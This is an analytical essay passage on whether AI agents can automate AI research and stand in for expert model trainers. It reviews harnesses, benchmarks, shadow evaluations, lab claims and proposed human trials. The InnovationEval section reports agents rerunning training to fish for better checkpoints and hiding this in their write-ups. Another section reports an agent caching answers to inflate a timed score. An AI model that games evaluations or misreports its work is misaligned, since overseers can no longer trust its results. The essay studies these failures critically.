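Zhou and colleagues conclude that their results suggest a future in which anyone with GPUs, model tokens and an automatic way to score the wanted behaviour can have agents post-train a model for it. The $11,800 cost supports this conclusion, since a small company or a determined individual could afford it, but the rest of the evidence supports it less well.

Much of the expertise is built into the agents' environment. The starter code covered dataset building, fine-tuning, GRPO, interactive training, distillation, puzzle generation and merging, all on established training software. Other programs queued jobs, sent results to the agents as soon as they arrived, recorded where each model came from and restored an agent's work when it lost its machine, which happened three times. Jobs occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available hours. In PostTrainBench, where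 agents had to build everything themselves, Opus 4.5 lost more than half of its run because of one bad estimate of training time.

The researchers developed this environment over several campaigns. After each one, they read the agents' logs for slow steps, confusing commands and repeated workarounds, and improved the tools. Earlier versions prescribed a form for every recipe and required approval for every experiment, but the researchers removed these rules because they held stronger agents back. That conflicts a little with AutoTrainess, where rules helped. Both findings may hold if rules make up for habits that weaker agents lack but hinder agents that already have them. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are both older than Opus 5.5, and DeepSeek, the weaker of the two, gained more from the rules. If so, the choice between a strict and a loose harness depends on how strong the agent is.

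Nobody has measured how much the environment contributes. The researchers tested the starter code alone but never ran the agents without it. PostTrainBench is the closest comparison, but it used older models and ten GPU-hours per run, compared with about 3,300 for the Athanor campaign. The 30% that the starter code reached by itself leaves out part of the human contribution. For example, the job manager raises no score on its own, but it let the agents complete hundreds of experiments in four days.

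One human intervention also changed the agents' behaviour, although it included no research advice. The instructions had left out the rule that only the team's best model would count. For almost 16 hours the agents read one another's files but left no notes for teammates and took none of their models. Then the operator told them the rule. One agent fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later, and from hour 21 every new best model combined the work of several agents. The message needed no training expertise, but its effect shows how much an omission in the instructions can matter, and the operator knew the experiment well enough to correct it.

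Automatic scoring is also hard to set up. The researchers had to pick tests that together stood for general ability, write programs to grade the answers, and build a matching hidden test for each one. They also removed 40,113 examples from the public data because they overlapped with test questions, a step that a beginner might skip. Some of what people want from a model is hard to score at all. Lambert observes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, part of his course on post-training, that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week with almost the same benchmark scores. People learned which one suited them by using both, a test that an agent can't run overnight.

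The environment is open, so other groups don't have to build it themselves. In that sense the skill barrier has fallen for everyone who can install Athanor. Those groups would still rely on the researchers' judgement about what to test and which public data to include, and would need to use their own if they wanted something different.

It would also be relying on stronger models. The agents couldn't call a teacher model, but the publishers of their main dataset had distilled it from one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result therefore reflects what agents can build from public resources, not from the base model alone. Others had already published enough good examples for mathematics, code and household chores, but large logic puzzles were closer to lacking them. On those puzzles, four of the strongest agents available, with 32 GPUs and a well-made environment, were still 15 points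 behind the company that had a bigger model to learn from.

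## Deciding what to try and judging the result

In nearly every training experiment described so far, somebody set the goal in advance and a program scored the attempts. A research team working on its own has to decide which of many possible changes are worth GPU time, whether a small gain is real, when to give up on an idea, and whether a change that helps a small model will also help a large one. Researchers often call this skill taste or judgment, and a team needs it even when its code works.

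### What judgment saves

Suppose a change to a recipe raises a model's test score by one point on average, and scores from identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. A team that trains once with the change and once without it will see the change do worse about 24% of the time, and may throw away a good idea. With four runs of each, the figure falls to about 8%, but the test takes four times as much compute. Conversely, a team that trains the same unchanged model ten times and keeps the best score will, on average, see a false gain of about 1.5 points.

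A team can't repeat every test, so it has to judge which disappointing results deserve another run. A good idea implemented with a bug looks much like a bad idea, and the team has to guess which it has. It also has to guess whether the result depends on the size of the experiment, as it did with Microsoft AI's repetitive science text.

Automatic scoring and quick experiments remove much of this need. Karpathy's loop kept about one change in 35, but each test took five minutes, so it found a useful change roughly every three hours. If each test took a week on a large cluster, the same success rate would yield one useful change every eight months. Someone with poor judgment can therefore make up for it by running more experiments, as long as the experiments are small and a program can score them.

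### How well agents climb

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Chinese company Meituan, studied climbing in detail. They gave seven models the same 36 tasks three times each, for 756 runs. Seven tasks involved developing models, 15 improving software systems, ten solving puzzles and four writing low-level GPU code. Each task began with a working but deliberately poor solution, which the agent had two to 12 hours to improve. A program scored the result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting solution and one written by an expert.

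Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, at 0.739. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 when the team averaged all three attempts, but 0.122 when it counted only each model's best attempt. So a weaker model can often reach a good solution if its user runs it several times and keeps the best attempt. On these tasks, the program picks the best attempt, so the user needs no skill to choose it.

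The team also scored three parts of the process. "Solution framing" measures how early and how high the agent's best score rises, as a stand-in for choosing good directions. "Execution" measures whether its changes run and give correct results, and "feedback control" measures whether it keeps its gains and recovers from changes that make things worse. The seven models scored between 0.880 and 0.967 on execution, 0.473 and 0.612 on framing, and 0.772 and 0.928 on feedback control. These scales measure different things, so the lower framing scores don't by themselves mean that agents choose badly. All the models were reliable at execution, and they differed more on the other two. On the model-development tasks, they had their highest execution score (0.985) and their lowest feedback control (0.743), so they could almost always produce something that ran but were more likely to lose earlier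 gains.

Li and colleagues then looked at each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and found only three that used a new method. Opus 4.8 first sorted the solutions and people checked only those it marked as new, so the real number may be a little higher. Most of the others adapted or combined known techniques. Zhang reports in *InnoGym* that, on 18 engineering and scientific tasks, some agents found new approaches but gained little because the approaches weren't robust.

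Someone copying a recipe mostly needs known techniques, so the shortage of new methods matters less to that person than a weakness the team found when agents reused their own experience. Each model wrote down lessons from one task and applied them to others, and two of them remembered a lesson accurately but misjudged where it applied. Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a caching trick, which saves time only when inputs repeat, to inputs that were mostly unique. Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned to compute an answer during the warm-up and return the stored copy during the timed test, which raised its score sharply without making the calculation faster. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved most. The number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none, partly because its notes stressed checking results and undoing bad changes.

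### Two questions with no score

Most research questions have no program that can score the answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two such questions with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. The agent could not have memorised the findings or looked them up, and the reviewers had spent months on the problem.

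The original authors had submitted both papers to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The goal of the second was a detector for models like TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. The detector had to raise an alarm when new data made the model less accurate and stay quiet when the data changed harmlessly.

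Each agent ran Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 for model fees, separate GPU credits, internet access and 120 hours. It could also send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The team stepped in three times, to work around a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline to six days and to ask for clearer writing.

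The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and repaired their own GPU environments, including four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Of the 11 of the team's collaborators who predicted how the engineering would go, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1. They thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own first ideas, and they gave the personality paper 3 out of 4 for originality. The problems began when the first experiments gave disappointing results.

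Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five failures, including poor judgment about what counts as a convincing result. The agents tested ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, rejected them, and presented the weak negative results as findings. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector agent's paper, called this reasoning "a huge leap".

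The agents also didn't respond creatively to criticism. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One reason may be that the AI reviews listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. An inexperienced person reading the same reviews would probably also have trouble telling which objections were fatal.

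Within the first 14 hours, the detector agent had also ruled out all six approaches it considered. It never looked for a seventh, although it had more than 100 hours left and tests as small as the ones it had run can easily miss a real effect.

The agents also used their time and money badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected it again. The agents also lost track of their instructions over time. Both exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified their papers before review, and one never used its strongest reviewing tool.

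The team repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes, but otherwise it failed in much the same ways.

Two questions are a small sample, and both were about research that has to be new to succeed. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its sweeping negative claim. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and the team released the reviews and logs so that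 others could check its reading. Their co-authors disagreed about whether to blame the agents' lack of creativity, poor reasoning or habit of settling on the first conclusion.

Newer models may do better, but some evidence suggests that the problem persists. Anthropic's staff wrote that Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026, shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" and overestimates how novel small variations on existing work are (quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). They were describing a biology exercise, so this is only indirect evidence about machine learning.

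### Rediscovering a method that people had found

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, designed InnovationEval, a test with an open-ended search and a numerical score. An agent has to invent a post-training method that improves a model as much as one that people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the whole Athanor campaign used, and no internet access.

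Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 found a method comparable to SDPO. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. The part of its work that followed the rules achieved 15% at a similar training time, and that part seems to have come from existing methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve the model.

Both agents claimed more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up omitted its own. This is the same error as training an unchanged model ten times and keeping the best score, except that the transcripts show both agents recognised that it would inflate their results.

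Kirgis and colleagues found no cheating of this kind. Their agents started with attractive claims and abandoned them, perhaps too readily. The difference may come from the task, since an agent that has to beat a score has a reason to keep looking for a favorable result. Both habits are a problem for an inexperienced user, because an agent might report that a workable idea had failed or that a useless one had succeeded, and the user would have to check the experiments to find out.

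The researchers also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both models seemed to remember its details. Astra achieved the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate run, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result, which suggests that the agents had trouble both thinking of the idea and implementing it.

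Owen (2026) answers the full report's question with a "No". But the test covers a single method, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

### How much of the work agents now do

The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected this order of events, thinking that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Measuring how far the automation has gone requires a list of what researchers do, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at one. It divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring training runs and keeping a cluster healthy. It also rates how far current AI automates each task.

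| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | All of the work |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up | Works as before |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task | Drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts of the task | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
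| 5 | Works alone from start to finish | Little or nothing |

The compilers describe their ratings as quite subjective. They split the tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe, into finer pieces because people disagree about those tasks most. The difference between a rating of 3 and a rating of 4 is important for anyone without experience, because at 3 the person has to make the decisions, while at 4 she can make a general request but still has to notice when the agent goes wrong.

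A count of automated tasks is also a poor measure of speed. If agents do a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. With half of the work done 100 times as fast, that is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or just under twice as fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the shadow-evaluation team, applies this rule, known as Amdahl's law, to AI research. If agents speed up everything that a program can score, the unscored decisions will limit how fast the project goes.

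The laboratories report more impressive results than outside testers do. In an Anthropic experiment summarised by Kirgis and colleagues, agents working in parallel found better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and outperformed people in a limited comparison. Anthropic also reported that its automated researchers mitigated all ten of their target failures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Epoch AI uses "leads" for its rating of 4, where a person still supervises.

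OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the news site Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI also said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical document released with the model doesn't mention this.

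These are the laboratories' own measures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work in its index. An agent that leads a task at Anthropic or OpenAI also works beside experts who chose the task, built the tools and tests around it, and can see when the result looks wrong. The reports don't conflict with the rejected papers, because the shadow evaluations removed the experts after the question was set, and the work that then went badly was work that experts in a laboratory would normally do.

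In an outside assessment from November 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

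METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers told METR they mostly use the models as assistants. In informal polls, staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, and the highest is far above the company-wide figure of 1.9. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

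The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so the real improvement may be smaller. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing it as information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, the most valuable advice on using agents for this work is itself unpublished know-how.

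### Following and leading

Most of these tests asked agents to find something new. A group that only wants a capable model can try to reproduce what others have already done, which takes less judgment.

One reason is that a follower starts with better odds that a method works. In the earlier example, a change that helps looks worse in a single comparison 24% of the time, while a change that does nothing looks worse half the time. Suppose a leader thinks an untested idea has a 10% chance of working. After one bad comparison, the chance falls to about 5%, and she is usually right to move on. A follower who knows that a competent team made the same method work might start at 90%. After the same bad comparison, the chance is still about 81%, so it makes sense to look for a bug. The published result gives the follower confidence that the leader could get only from judgment or many more runs.

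A published recipe also gives the person following it a target score, so an agent can work on improving a number instead of answering an open-ended question. GPT-5.5 did much better in the NanoGPT speedrun when it could read other contestants' methods, although it also had more time. The agents' tendency to make the same choices, as when all four Athanor agents picked the same main dataset, is also less of a problem for someone following a recipe. It hinders a search for something better, but the familiar choice may be adequate.

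A small company that borrows methods from others can also miss part of the gain from each one and still end up with a capable model. An agent that only partly reproduces SDPO's result fails Epoch's test, but it would still give the company a somewhat better model than it started with.

InnovationEval is some evidence against this argument, because three models that had the recipe fell short of it. Like a follower, Fable 5.1 had a method that had already worked, but after several bad results it dropped the method, as a leader might have. Having the recipe is different from using it as a reason to keep looking for the bug, and an experienced engineer is likely to be able to do both.

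The argument is weakest where the follower's conditions differ from those in the paper. The 90% in the example assumes that a method that worked for someone else will work for the follower. That can be false at a new scale, as it was for Microsoft AI's science-heavy data mixture. It can be false on a new chip, because a design that saves arithmetic can still run more slowly, as one of the company's did. It can also be false with new data, because a learning rate or a set of practice problems that suits one collection of examples may not suit another, and a follower often can't get the original data.

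When the conditions change, the follower also no longer has a published score to aim for. If a model trained on different data with four times as many parameters does worse than the published one, the cause could be a bug, a setting that needs adjusting, or a recipe that doesn't work at that size. Each calls for a different response, so the follower needs the same judgment the leader did to tell which it is. An agent that gives up after a few small tests, or repeats a run until the score looks better, would give the follower the wrong answer.

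A follower can avoid some of these decisions by copying the original conditions along with the recipe, using the same base model, public data, common GPUs and a similar scale. These conditions are easy to match when post-training a small open-weight model. To match them when pretraining a large model, a follower would need the original developer's data and thousands of the same chips. Otherwise it has to run its own tests at several sizes, which requires more compute and someone who can interpret the results. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents can adapt a published recipe to a new size, dataset or chip, so it is unclear how much of that interpretation they could do.

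## What a person without training experience can achieve

Agent benchmarks mostly measure what agents do without human direction, and company reports describe what they do for experts. Neither shows what a beginner could achieve with the same tools. A beginner might make an agent do worse by asking for the wrong thing or accepting a bad result, but might also make it do better by catching mistakes that are obvious to anyone. For example, four agents in SINGULARITY-BENCH's mid-training task stopped with most of their 12 hours left, and a beginner could have told them to continue.

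### Four groups and a gap

To measure how far an assistant replaces skill, researchers need results from four groups on the same task: novices alone, novices with an assistant, experts alone and experts with an assistant. A novice here is someone who has never trained a language model, though she may know how to program. "Alone" means with papers, manuals and a search engine, but no AI. The share of the skill gap that the assistant closes is then

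share closed = (novice with assistant − novice alone) / (expert alone − novice alone)

The fraction is the novice's uplift, the improvement the assistant gives her, divided by her initial gap to the expert.

Suppose each person has a week and one GPU server to post-train a small open-weight model, and a hidden test scores the result out of 100. These scores are invented:

| | Alone | With an assistant |
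|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 34 |
| Expert | 50 | 80 |

The assistant closed (34 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 60%, of the gap between beginners and unassisted experts. But it helped the experts even more, so the gap between the two groups grew from 40 points to 46 when both used it. The 60% is the relevant figure for whether beginners can now do what only experts could do before, and the 46 points for whether they can compete with professionals.

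The fraction is unreliable when experts are barely better than novices. If the experts had scored 12 alone, a two-point error in the novices' score with an assistant would change the result by 100 percentage points. The fraction can also exceed 100%, or fall below zero if the assistant lowers the novices' score.

A fifth group, the agent working alone from the written task, would show what the novice contributes. If the agent alone also scored 34, she added nothing, and a benchmark would have predicted her result. If it scored 25, she added nine points, and if it scored 45, she lowered the score by 11.

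Few published tests of model training include a novice. PostTrainBench and SINGULARITY-BENCH compare what agents produce on their own with models and software built by professionals. RE-Bench tested people, but they were experts. The Prime Intellect staff who supervised the speedrun agents are professional model trainers. Hugging Face tested whether an agent could choose a better mixture of training data for a model that reads images as well as text. The agent ran the search, but this was still a case of experts using an assistant, because the agent drew on a data pool that five researchers had spent months building and optimising, with more than 200,000 H100-hours of computing. It also used the company's own harness for filtering data, labelling images and submitting training runs.

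PostTrainBench's scores can't be used in the formula to measure what a novice can achieve. Its averages for the base models, the best agent's models and the official releases would give (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36%, but that measures how close an agent came to a company's release. The 7.5% is what a model scores before anyone trains it, and a novice with a tutorial might do better than that, or might break the model and do worse. The developers of the official releases had far more than the agent's ten hours on one GPU. Nobody was directing the agent, so the 23.2% belongs to the fifth group.

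Students who build a small chatbot in van Duijn and colleagues' course are perhaps the closest example of novices training models. They have a teacher, a syllabus and a codebase written for learners, so their success mainly shows that the skill can be taught. No controlled trial of beginners training language models with agents is well known.

### One researcher and Mirendil-Base

The strongest case for doing without a large team comes from Mirendil, a San Francisco start-up founded by two former Anthropic researchers. In October 2026 it announced a coding model, Mirendil-Base, in "Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team" (Mirendil, 2026). The company says one researcher, working with agents, pretrained the model from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute.

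The model is far larger than anything in the agent benchmarks. According to 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the announcement, it has between 100 and 500 billion parameters. By the same account, such a project usually takes at least several dozen people, and hundreds at the biggest companies. Mirendil also barred the researcher and the agents from using an existing pretraining framework or inheriting any code. They wrote the training software, the architecture and the data pipeline on top of two general libraries, PyTorch and JAX, and could consult popular open-source projects as examples. They used only public data, and did not distill another model or train on synthetic text. Agents wrote more than 99% of the code.

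Mirendil tested the model on seven code repositories that appeared after training. As with autoresearch, the score is bits per byte, where lower is better. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) gives these figures:

| Model | Bits per byte | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.193 | Post-trained |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 | Base |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 | Post-trained |
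| DeepSeek V4 Pro Base | 0.243 | Base |
| Nemotron 550B Base | 0.247 | Base |

Mirendil-Base does about 9% and 10% better than the other two base models, which is the fairest comparison. Post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, because it pulls the model towards answering questions. So the win over GLM-5.3 means less than it seems, and 字母榜 points out that Kimi K3's lead over Mirendil-Base means more. Mirendil-Base also specialises in code, while the models it was compared with are general-purpose, and the test consisted entirely of code.

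These are the company's own scores on repositories it chose. They measure how well the model predicts code, which EconoTimes notes is different from performance on an independent test of coding tasks. A model can predict code well and still need a lot of work before it can fix a bug. Mirendil has since post-trained the company's model into one called Fern, which can hold ten million tokens of context. Larger models were in training at the time of the announcement. One was about 80% complete, and another, with at least two trillion parameters, was about 19% complete.

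Even if every number is right, the low cost is weaker evidence about agents than it looks, because a good recipe can make pretraining cheap whether a person or an agent writes the code. Magic, another start-up, claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base for about $0.5 million of compute, and that a run costing about $4 million clearly beat every public base model at predicting text. It credits a recipe it had been improving for a long time. Mirendil also reports efficiency gains from its architecture, data mixture and low-level GPU code, and somebody had to judge whether those gains were real.

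At Mirendil, the researcher chose what to try, decided which results to trust and stepped in when necessary. Agents ran the experiments and tracked down the errors. 字母榜 reports that the company thinks the bottleneck has moved from the team to compute, data and the judgment of whoever directs the agents.

Mirendil's staff included people with a great deal of experience in AI research. Behnam Neyshabur, the chief executive, spent more than five years at Alphabet and co-led research on reasoning for Google's Gemini models, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026). He also co-invented SAM, a widely used training method, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026). Harsh Mehta, the technology chief, built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automating AI research, at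 times as its only engineer. Kleiner Perkins' *Mirendil building the system that builds systems*, an investor's account, adds that both men had worked on pretraining for Gemini. In June the company had about 20 people, drawn from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The "one researcher" figure covers only the person who did the project. It leaves out the people who built the agents' tools, and colleagues may still have given advice, such as pointing out that a loss curve looked wrong.

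Mirendil-Base belongs in the expert-with-assistant cell of the table. If the account is accurate, agents cut the number of skilled people on a large pretraining run from dozens to one, but it is little evidence of how skilled that person has to be. Mirendil could test this by giving the same agents and budget to an ordinary programmer. 字母榜 doubts that an engineer picked at random could direct agents through a project like this.

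Mirendil intends its tools for people without training experience. According to The Next Web, the company's pitch is that a university biology laboratory could build a model of drug targets without a machine-learning team. Mirendil says that its agent tool, Lor, which was in private testing in November 2026, can run hundreds of agents for days at a time. If biologists with no training experience build good models with Lor, that will be evidence that such tools lower the skill needed, though building a model that predicts drug targets may be a much smaller job than building a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

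### What assistants did for experienced developers

Better evidence about people comes from randomised trials, none of which involved training a language model. METR ran a well-known trial on experts in 2025. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

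METR ran another trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI likely helped most on those tasks.

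Both trials compare experts working with and without an assistant, so they fill in the bottom row of the table for ordinary programming. The 2025 result is out of date as a measure of the tools. The gap between the developers' impressions and their measured times is probably more durable. It matters for accounts like Mirendil's, which rely on a company's own impression of how much its agents did. If experts misjudge how much an assistant helps with code they know well, a beginner's account of her first training run is even less reliable.

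Beginners may still gain more than experts do. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) lists studies of call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing in which less skilled workers tended to benefit most. It also cites an exception by Otis and colleagues, in which GPT-4's advice improved results for small business owners in Kenya who were already doing well and worsened them for those who were not. Advice on training recipes is more like this business advice than like a call-centre script, because the user has to work out which suggestions suit their situation and the feedback is slow.

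### Finishing the task without learning it

Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment for Anthropic on what people learn while an AI assistant helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. They all then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

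The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. The study reports this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 is 15% of 27. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

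Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
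| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the people in the third row, who pasted error messages into an assistant, spent the longest and learned the least, which should worry anyone who plans to learn model training that way.

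An assistant can therefore get someone through a task without teaching her to do it again on her own. Shen and Tamkin mention a similar result closer to machine learning. Wiles and colleagues had consultants without a technical background use AI for data-science work, and the consultants lost their new abilities when they no longer had the AI. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

A company that wants one small model, and will still have its agent next year, can accept an agent that does the work without teaching its user. The lack of learning matters when the agent gets stuck, because somebody then has to debug, and debugging is the skill that suffered most from AI use. A beginner who lets an agent build three small models and then starts a large one may know little more about diagnosing a failure than she did before the first.

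A 20-person pilot study by Shen and Tamkin shows how much the measured benefit of an AI assistant depends on what the person lacks. The programmers got no hints about basic Python syntax, and 60% of those without AI finished, compared with 90% of those with it. If we assume a Trio expert would always finish, the assistant closed (90 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 75%, of the gap. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints, because struggling with Python had nothing to do with learning Trio, and the assistant's speed advantage shrank until they couldn't distinguish it from chance. Much of the help it gave in the pilot fit on a page of notes. A trial of model training could mislead in the same way if the novices mostly get stuck installing software.

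The experiment lasted about an hour, tested people immediately, and used an old chat model. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be greater with agents, which write code even if the user doesn't ask a careful question.

### Novices in a laboratory

The closest precedent for a trial of beginners comes from biology. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted practical laboratory tasks, including growing cells.

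In results Active Site published in 2026, four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is well within chance, so the trial doesn't show that AI hurts performance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them.

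Few people would have predicted this from benchmarks, because models of that generation were already outscoring trained virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. A written question already contains the relevant facts, but a beginner in the lab has to notice and describe them, then carry out the answer by hand.

In model training, an agent with access to the GPUs can do the work and read the logs itself, whereas an assistant in a laboratory can only advise. Recognizing a bad loss curve is also easier to hand over to an AI than handling a pipette. Novices would therefore probably get more out of an agent in model training than the participants in Active Site's trial got out of a chatbot, though how much more is a guess. The trial is a reason not to infer either high or low uplift from a benchmark score.

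### A trial for model training

A good trial would assign participants randomly, as Active Site did, but also include experts, which Active Site's trial lacked. Post-training a small model is the obvious task, because each participant could do it with one server. The organisers would recruit programmers who had never trained a language model and engineers who had, and give an agent to a random half of each group. They would also run the agent alone several times, with only the written task.

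The choice of score decides how many people the trial needs. With a yes-or-no outcome that few people achieve, the numbers get large. Suppose AI really doubled success from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs about

n = 7.85 × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

people in each group, more than five times as many as Active Site had. A graded score needs far fewer. If the assistant shifted scores by 0.74 standard deviations, the size of the learning loss that Shen and Tamkin found, about 29 people a group would be enough. A hidden test of model quality is naturally a graded score, so this is a trial that somebody could afford. At $2 per GPU-hour, eight GPUs for a week cost about $2,700, and four groups of 30 people would use about $320,000 of computing. Wages would come on top, and the experts' wages might well cost more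 than the GPUs.

Keeping the control group from using AI would be harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, 25% still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. Checking recordings is manageable for an hour of work but would be tedious for a week of it. METR's second trial also suggests that good developers may refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI.

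The trial should also test whether people can tell when a result is false. Each participant could predict the hidden test score before seeing it. The organisers could also plant a trap, such as a dataset that contains copies of the visible test questions. A model trained on it would do very well on the visible test without improving on the hidden one. Recording whether the person or the agent noticed the problem, if either did, would show whether the novice is supervising the agent or only watching it.

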